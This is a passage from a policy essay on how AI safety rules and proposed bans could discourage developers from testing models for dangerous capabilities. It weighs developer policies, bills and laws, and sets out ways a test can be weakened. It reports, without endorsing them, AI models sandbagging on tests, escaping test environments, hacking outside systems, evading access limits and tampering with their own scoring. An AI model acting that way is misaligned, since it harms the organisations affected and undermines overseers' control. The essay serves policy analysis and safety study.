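In the essay's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The developer must ensure that determined users cannot get such advice from the model, and must make terrorists very unlikely to be able to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

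This is a graded response that ends in a ban, so its effect on testing depends on whether adequate safeguards exist. In the earlier numerical example, the firm tests voluntarily when a repair replaces the ban. If it doesn't know whether the repair will work, it tests only if it thinks the repair has more than about a 66 percent chance of working. A developer that has already built good safeguards therefore has less reason to avoid testing than one that has not.

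The Carnegie essay treats weak elicitation mainly as a technical problem and proposes giving experienced researchers enough time and resources. It does not directly address whether a developer might prefer those researchers to fail. It does warn that voluntary commitments are unlikely to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and it argues that the system will eventually need outside auditors and regulation.

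Most tests in 2024 were much easier than helping someone build a weapon. They might consist of biology questions, for example. A model that does badly on such questions probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may not be able to either. The essay therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once test results suggest that the capability is near. This moves the trigger from finding the capability towards failing to rule it out. A developer then needs test results to show that its model is still far from the threshold, though it still benefits if the model does badly on the tests.

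### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped two numerical rules, which had called for using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and for keeping a sixfold buffer below a threshold. It replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make. This could be a higher standard than 1 percent, but it would be harder for outsiders to check.

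A developer that has to rule out a capability must test its model for it, but ruling one out becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

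Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. The first two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons that currently require rare experts. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and the fourth covers AI that can automate or greatly speed up research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

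Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic give up the commitments openly rather than break them silently.

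Anthropic now promises to delay work in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make the same argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

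These promises therefore depend partly on what Anthropic knows about other companies. If it knows little about its competitors' models and safeguards, neither promise applies.

A model crosses the research threshold if Anthropic finds either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one, so if normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). Since July the policy has made clear that a steady or slowing overall rate does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

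No single test can settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so Anthropic would gain little by skipping one, and how it judges the evidence matters more. Staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether work can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic, must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway.

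Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. A finding that a model has crossed the threshold can therefore lead to outside review as well as a delay.

Anthropic can also change the policy, with the board's approval and after consulting the trust, as long as it publishes the new version. It did so four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. Definitions are bound to need revision when the science is so new, but a developer that can redefine a threshold has an easier way to avoid the consequences of crossing it than not testing.

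### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

At that time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reached High if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. OpenAI would not release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reached Critical if it could create an entirely new kind of threat. Such a model needed safeguards even during development. OpenAI based both thresholds on descriptions of possible harm that an internal group approved.

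OpenAI compared the help a model gave novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. With this fixed baseline, a model could not stay below the threshold just because other AI systems had become equally helpful. The choice of baseline affects a test's result, just as the choice of comparison group affects the result of a feeding study.

An earlier version of OpenAI's policy was stricter. According to the Carnegie essay, it barred OpenAI from releasing any model it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and from further developing any model it still rated "critical". Even under that version, a dangerous capability did not end work on a model if safeguards could lower its rating.

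Google DeepMind's policy was similar. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In 2024 the company said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would either pause release or development or take additional steps, such as running more precise tests. A first positive result could therefore lead to another test instead of a pause, much as a food plant's first positive swab for *Listeria* can lead to cleaning and retesting. The policy also let the company choose the safeguards for each case.

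METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI each had some condition for halting work but no such intention. This kind of policy leaves the most room for weak tests, because a company could stay below a threshold by failing to bring out a model's capabilities, without breaking the policy. All twelve companies expected to revise their policies.

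### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI proposal closest to the Delaney Clause. It would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or loss of power, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

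The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" to superintelligence, and the ban on deployment would cover use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

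As under the Delaney Clause, one finding would be enough to stop work, and the developer could not argue that the actual risk was small. Officials would still have some discretion over what counts as a trait. For example, they would have to decide when a model "greatly" accelerates research or when a false answer amounts to deception. Officials who thought a ban excessive could interpret these words narrowly, as the FDA tried to do with "induce".

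*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

In a Reason opinion piece, a critic of the bill argues that the ban would cover models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports this, since it said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the bill became law, a developer would have good reason not to help anyone make such an estimate.

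A banned model would be illegal even if its developer never tested it, because the ban depends on what the model can do. But skipping tests would deprive prosecutors of evidence. Criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial risk. Recklessness is easier to prove than wilful blindness, so a developer that ignored clear warnings and ran no tests could still be convicted. Prosecutors would have a much easier case, though, if the developer had itself reported a positive test.

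The ban could also affect safety research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to study how to detect deception, and outside evaluators may need their own copy of a model to test it thoroughly. Both activities could break a law against developing or possessing a system with a listed trait. The sponsors mention no research exemption in their summary. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that developers could repair some models instead of destroying them.

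The summary also defines superintelligence to include a system that people could "easily" modify to reach that level. A developer therefore could not rely on a clean test of an unmodified model and would need to find out what the model could do with more tools or training. This would require better elicitation, but it would also increase the chance of a finding that led to a ban.

A separate part of the bill would pause work on any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers can calculate how many operations they use, so they could not escape the pause by avoiding tests for dangerous capabilities. But they could train models just below the limit, as some chemical companies can save money by staying below a European tonnage threshold.

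After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public release. This is a clearance rule, so a company could not release an untested model if the department demanded test results.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Casar has also suggested a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. A narrower ban would still raise the same problem if it relied on developers' measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research.

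### Other bills and the laws in force

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers of advanced AI to submit all relevant information about their models to the Energy Department, which would test and approve the models before release (Reason, 2025). Developers could not skip the test or choose a weak one. But they would still know their models better than the department does, and they might avoid producing internal results they would have to submit.

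In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that aims to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law. The bill targets development, but someone would still have to judge whether a system was superintelligent, so developers could have the same reason to avoid measuring its capabilities.

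Anthropic has circulated a bill in the US Congress that takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the draft, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would be unlikely to lose its product over a single bad test result, so it would have less reason to fear testing. But the original Toxic Substances Control Act put a similar burden of proof on EPA, and companies benefited from having no data. The effect of the bill would therefore depend on whether the government could get evidence that the developer had not chosen to produce.

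California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds and assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set the thresholds or ban a model that crosses one. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

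California's law can make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer commits in its framework to halting work at a certain threshold, it breaks the law by continuing past that point. This protects the public from empty promises, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate documents, so the state may not be able to enforce everything in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

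The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the highest level has to define a new one.

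A European developer cannot legally leave such a model untested, and reaching a risk level does not automatically ban the model. The developer may still prefer a test that places its model at a lower level, because a higher level can require costly safeguards.

### Which rules could discourage testing

The precursor ban in Sanders and Casar's bill would create the strongest incentive to avoid testing, because after a single finding a developer could lose its model and its managers could go to prison. The voluntary versions of coordinated pausing could also discourage testing. The incentive is weaker under developers' own policies, because a company can usually add safeguards, interpret the evidence or revise its thresholds. Under those policies, the incentive is strongest when the safeguards do not yet exist.

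The laws in California and New York give developers little reason to fear a ban, though a bad result could still be used against them in a lawsuit. A pause based on computing power gives developers no reason to avoid capability tests. Where a test is compulsory, as in Europe, the main concern is how well it is done.

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Who tests | If nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
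| Coordinated pausing (2023 proposal) | Failed test | Several developers pause | Developers or a shared auditor | No pause in the voluntary versions; a breach in the legal one |
| If-then commitment | Capability found or near | Safeguards, or delay until they are ready | Developer, ideally with outside auditors | No safeguards, unless the developer must first rule the capability out |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Company judges that a model has crossed a threshold | Safeguards and risk reports; delay in two situations | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic must still publish a risk report |
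| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies (December 2025) | Model reaches a threshold | Safeguards or delay | Mainly the developer | The company breaks its own policy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: precursor ban | System has a listed trait | Ban and criminal penalties | Developer and a new agency | The ban still applies but is harder to enforce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | At least 10²⁵ training operations | Work stops until new rules exist | No capability test needed | No difference |
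| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Plan to release an advanced model | Government approval needed | Energy Department | No release |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | Government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Court can block the model | Depends on the final text | Government has less evidence |
| California and New York laws | Being a large developer of advanced models | Duty to publish safety plans and report incidents | Mainly the developer | A breach if the developer's binding plan promised the test |
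| European Union AI Act | Building one of the most capable general-purpose models | Duty to evaluate it and reduce risks | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer breaks the law |

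## How developers might test less for dangerous capabilities

No government has yet enforced a rule that permanently bans an AI model once a test finds a dangerous capability. Any account of how developers would behave under such a rule is therefore an inference. It can draw on the four premises of the decision model, the known ways capability tests miss capabilities, and what developers did in 2025 and 2026, when the consequences of a bad result were much less severe than a ban.

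### The four premises

Under the precursor ban in Sanders and Casar's bill, a developer that finds a banned capability could lose its model, and its managers could go to prison. The developer could go back to an older model, as a sweet maker can switch from Red No. 3 to another dye. But if models gain the banned capability as they improve generally, every better model will have it too, and the developer will lose its future products as well as its present one.

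Developers also control most of the testing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, outside evaluators see models before release only because companies choose to let them. European law requires evaluations, but the developer does much of the evaluating.

If a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on strangers, and the developer could not pay for it. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofit groups.

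Some executives of AI companies have said that AI could destroy humanity. An executive who believes this has a personal reason to test that dye makers don't have, because the executive would die too. The reason is weaker if the executive also expects a competitor to build the same thing anyway, because the company would then be giving up its product without removing the danger.

The fourth premise, that nobody else will find the hazard soon, depends on whether the model is public. In the earlier numerical example, the firm tests voluntarily once outsiders have more than a 52.5 percent chance of finding the hazard first. Users and researchers probe a released model constantly, so the chance may well be that high. For a model that only the developer's staff can use, the chance is probably close to zero.

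### Six choices that weaken a test

A developer can get a clean result without falsifying anything. It makes at least six choices that affect a test's sensitivity, and it can describe each one truthfully.

A developer chooses which dangers to test for, so it might test thoroughly for help with biological weapons and hardly at all for hacking. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that evaluators can only look for dangers they have thought of, and that a model trained on unusual data may have abilities nobody expected.

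The difficulty of the tests matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, imagine all dangers ranked on a single scale, with tests that detect each level at a certain rate. Suppose that a model has passed a capability threshold. The probability that no test shows this is

*e*^(−*R*)

where *R* is the sum of the detection rates over all the levels between the threshold and the model's true level. If the rate is 1 per unit of danger throughout, a model one unit past the threshold escapes detection 37 percent of the time, and a model three units past it 5 percent of the time. If the developer halves the rate, the model has to be six units past the threshold before the chance of missing it falls to 5 percent. If all the tests measure skills below the threshold, *R* is zero and the tests never show that the model has crossed it. Real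 dangers do not line up so neatly, but the formula explains how a developer can run many tests and still leave a gap where it matters.

Elicitation can greatly change a test's result. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which researchers first found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. A rule with a 50 percent threshold would have cleared the model on the first team's result but not on the second's. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that does not check for this may get a result that makes its model look safer.

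The number of tries has a more predictable effect. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2 percent of tries, the probability that ten tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. With a hundred tries, it is 0.13. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible, with 95 percent confidence, if every try fails.

| Tries | Chance of missing a 2 percent success rate | Highest plausible success rate after a clean result |
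|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of tries, a developer that stops after ten tries will usually see nothing, while a criminal who tries a hundred times will usually succeed at least once. This assumes that the tries are independent. If the model instead always succeeds with one phrasing of the request in fifty and never with the others, its average success rate is still 2 percent. Testing a hundred randomly chosen phrasings will miss the capability 13 percent of the time, but repeating one randomly chosen phrasing a hundred times will miss it 98 percent of the time.

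Developers also decide when to test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing just before release is too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it may act on its own inside the company. METR wanted developers to test at least before their staff used a model widely. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. It applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal models, for the risk that the internal models get around human oversight.

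Late tests tend to be short as well. Some evaluators told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model and now get days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that a model near a threshold needs more testing time. A fixed testing period is therefore less sensitive for the models whose results are most likely to matter.

A developer's fifth choice is how much access to give evaluators. Evaluators often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they make fewer attempts. A developer can also let them test only a version with its safeguards switched on. They then measure the model and its safeguards together, and the model may prove more dangerous once users get around the safeguards.

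Developers can have good reasons to limit access, since reducing a model's safeguards can make tests more sensitive but also more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company gives cybersecurity evaluators models with reduced safeguards so that they can measure capabilities accurately. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned that models running this way had broken into real computer systems. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until evaluators had agreed to stricter precautions.

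Finally, someone has to interpret borderline results. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model scores 48, with a margin of error of 6. The developer can truthfully report either that the model is below the threshold or that it cannot rule out a crossing. It has more freedom to pick the convenient answer if it did not commit beforehand to how it would interpret such a result. Anthropic made a related mistake when reviewing its training tasks. Automated monitors had flagged some tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have.

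### Evidence on current tests

Developers often leave out the details that would let outsiders judge how sensitive a test was. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew on earlier reviews of developers' published reports and found that many gave too little detail about how the company ran its tests, what the results were, and how they affected its conclusions. Readers often could not tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked an ability or that the testers had failed to bring it out. Companies sometimes gave results only for models with safeguards in place.

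McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies, and listed what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. Their list covers most of the six choices. Under their list, a company should describe the elicitation, the number of runs and any active safeguards. The company should also state which results would have shown that the model has or lacks the capability, whether it set these conditions in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

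In one example, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a test of laboratory knowledge, which it used for its o3 model, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This was a reasonable improvement, but a harder test produces lower scores, so a reader who compared the new score with an old threshold would think the model safer than it was.

A complete report can still describe a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may present detailed paperwork as proof that they tested thoroughly.

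Companies have also manipulated tests to raise their scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that some companies tried several versions of a model on commercial benchmarks, where a high score attracts customers, and tuned those versions to do well. They worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests. On those tests the developer would want a low score, which takes much less effort to get.

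Outside evaluators could correct for this, but they depend on the companies they evaluate. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought the short deadlines and limited access resulted from this dependence. An evaluator who expects to lose access after an unwelcome finding has some of the same reasons as the developer to test less thoroughly. But Axios gives no example of a company cutting off an evaluator because of such a finding.

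None of this proves that developers weaken tests on purpose, because good tests are expensive and hard to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws. He told Axios that he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A developer that rushed its tests in good faith could publish a report very similar to one from a developer that preferred not to find dangerous capabilities.

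### The trial with 153 novices

Even careful researchers can run a test that is too weak. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

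Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But so few people succeeded that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. It would have had a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent.

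Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Weak elicitation may also have reduced the effect. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

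Nothing in the trial suggests that anyone was avoiding a finding. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, hid from the judges which group each sample came from, and reported the lack of sensitivity themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, was one of the two funders but had no authority over the design. The researchers also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

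The trial's usefulness to a developer would depend on the rule. If a ban applied only when a study found a significant effect, this trial would not trigger it. But if the developer had to show that its model did not double a novice's chances, the same data would not be enough.

### When warnings become evidence

Even if a developer avoids testing, its own statements may be enough for others to accuse it of knowing the danger. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the state's law against unfair competition and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers.

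Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. They point to recent incidents and support much of their case with the companies' own words. They cite a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

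No court has ruled on these allegations, and a prediction about AI in general is much weaker evidence than a test showing that a particular model can help make a weapon. But the lawsuit illustrates Wagner's argument that what a chemical company learns and says can help the people who sue it. Company lawyers may therefore advise executives and researchers to write down less, as Meta's lawyers appear to have done.

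The lawsuit could also have the opposite effect. A company that has publicly said its product may be catastrophic can't easily plead ignorance later, so it gains less from not testing. It may even need good tests to show that it took care. Companies also can't always stay silent about risks, because American securities law penalises them for hiding serious ones from people who buy their shares. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in a document for investors.

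### Findings that developers acted on

Developers have often looked for dangers and published what they found, even when it cost them money. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological and other weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had seen. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the possibility that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring the stronger safeguards.

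The new safeguards included more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model, and AI classifiers that blocked dangerous answers about biological weapons. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company could remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them, so it had a reason to keep testing.

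In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their records.

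Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR to review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine. The search found no other case as serious as the first four. A company trying to avoid findings would be unlikely to search so widely, although Anthropic might have missed the fourth case if it had not promised records to an outside reviewer.

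On October 9, Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, although it judged that the known cases had done minimal harm. A month later, the nonprofits' lawsuit included among its first examples of harm a false report sent to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model.

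OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its latest models, even though it considered the incident that prompted the pause less serious than earlier ones. On September 20, one of its models got around the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company decided not to restart that training run. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

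Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months and that the company expected to pause again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had also accepted significant costs and delays in August to improve security. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, OpenAI described the stronger defences it had in place when it resumed training.

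Voluntary disclosure has limits, however. In September the evaluator Transluce reported that AI agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of Condon's article. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the August pause a positive sign but cautioned that market pressure might keep companies from taking enough time.

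### Would they have disclosed as much under a ban?

In all these cases the developer could fix the problem and carry on. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's models had reached the highest level in the company's own policy, and that the new safety measures would increase the computing needed for development by 20 percent. That is a large expense, but it is closer to the cost of fixing a product than of losing one. The companies also had little reason to fear the federal government. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

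The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act counts hacking among its forbidden traits. If the bill had been law in July, the same disclosures would have been far riskier for the companies, because reporting that a model had broken into other organisations' systems would have come close to admitting a violation.

Developers would therefore probably have disclosed less under a permanent ban, though the reduction would probably have varied by case. Hugging Face could have gone public about the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI would have gained little from silence. But according to 北京商报, two of the organisations that Claude had accessed noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A ban would be most likely to suppress cases like these, which only the developer can discover, and it would give a company good reason not to search 481 million records for them.

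The inference could be wrong. A criminal law would also penalize concealment, and employees who worry about AI might report what their managers hid. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development, so they may care about more than their companies' profits. But nobody can test their sincerity while disclosure harms their companies so much less than a ban would.

### How far AI models resemble chemicals

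Developers have a reason to test that chemical companies usually lack, because customers will pay for some dangerous capabilities. An AI company can sell a model's skill at finding software flaws or planning biology experiments, whereas a dye maker can't sell its dye's power to cause tumours. The AI company will therefore measure these skills even under a strict safety rule. Axios reports, for example, that Cisco built its own test for its security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do.

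Companies' commercial need to test their models provides only partial protection. Few honest customers want a model that deceives people or helps make a biological weapon, so a company has little commercial reason to measure those abilities. Commercial tests also measure only whether a model is useful, so a developer could learn that its model is excellent at biology without testing whether it could guide a novice through making a virus.

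Outsiders provide a second check on AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Chemicals have had far fewer curious users, and few people have the means to run a two-year rat study. But outsiders cannot examine a model they don't know exists. A rule that punished findings about released models could lead a developer to keep its most capable model inside the company, where it could still speed up research but only employees could discover what it can do.

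AI tests also lack accepted standards like the minimum group sizes that keep animal studies of chemicals from being too weak. No comparable rule sets how many tries or how much elicitation an AI test needs. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do, and that a test can prove a model has a capability but can never provide strong evidence that it lacks one. A court would therefore struggle to tell a deliberately weak test from an honest one that missed a capability.

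False positives may be a larger problem for AI as well. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests before the trial with novices, yet the trial found no significant benefit from using them in the laboratory. A ban based on written tests could therefore remove models that give criminals little practical help.

### Experiments that a ban could forbid

A thorough test of an AI model can create the danger it is meant to detect, whereas a feeding study does not change the chemical being tested. The strongest form of elicitation trains the model on the dangerous task, and if this succeeds, the developer has a model that is better at the task than the original. A law against building or possessing such a model could therefore make the most sensitive tests illegal, while a law that only forbade releasing it would not.

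Some safety research creates dangerous models on purpose. In 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 faulty tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, to find out whether such training makes it misbehave elsewhere. They then placed it in simulations in which another AI model imitated the computers it was trying to use, so its actions had no real effects. The model broke out of simulated confinement, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

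The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The comparison gave Anthropic evidence that faulty tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, and supported its view that removing such tasks is worth the expense. To make the comparison, Anthropic had to build a model with several of the traits listed in Sanders and Casar's bill.

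Supporters of a ban can reply that such a model is dangerous even in a laboratory, because it could escape or someone could steal it. A general exemption for research would also be easy to abuse, since a developer could describe almost any training run as an experiment. METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers have to take strict security measures long before anyone uses the results. Similar rules would have let Anthropic run its experiment if its laboratory was secure enough. A ban on possession with no exemption would have prevented the experiment and also stopped outside researchers from checking the company's claims.

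## Rule designs that reward testing

A firm gains by not testing when a finding would hurt it badly, it controls the tests, other people bear much of the harm from the hazard, and nobody else is likely to find the hazard soon. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by changing any one of these conditions. Regulators have used some remedies for decades, and researchers have tried one in a randomised trial, but others exist mainly as proposals in law journals.

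### Leniency for firms that report themselves

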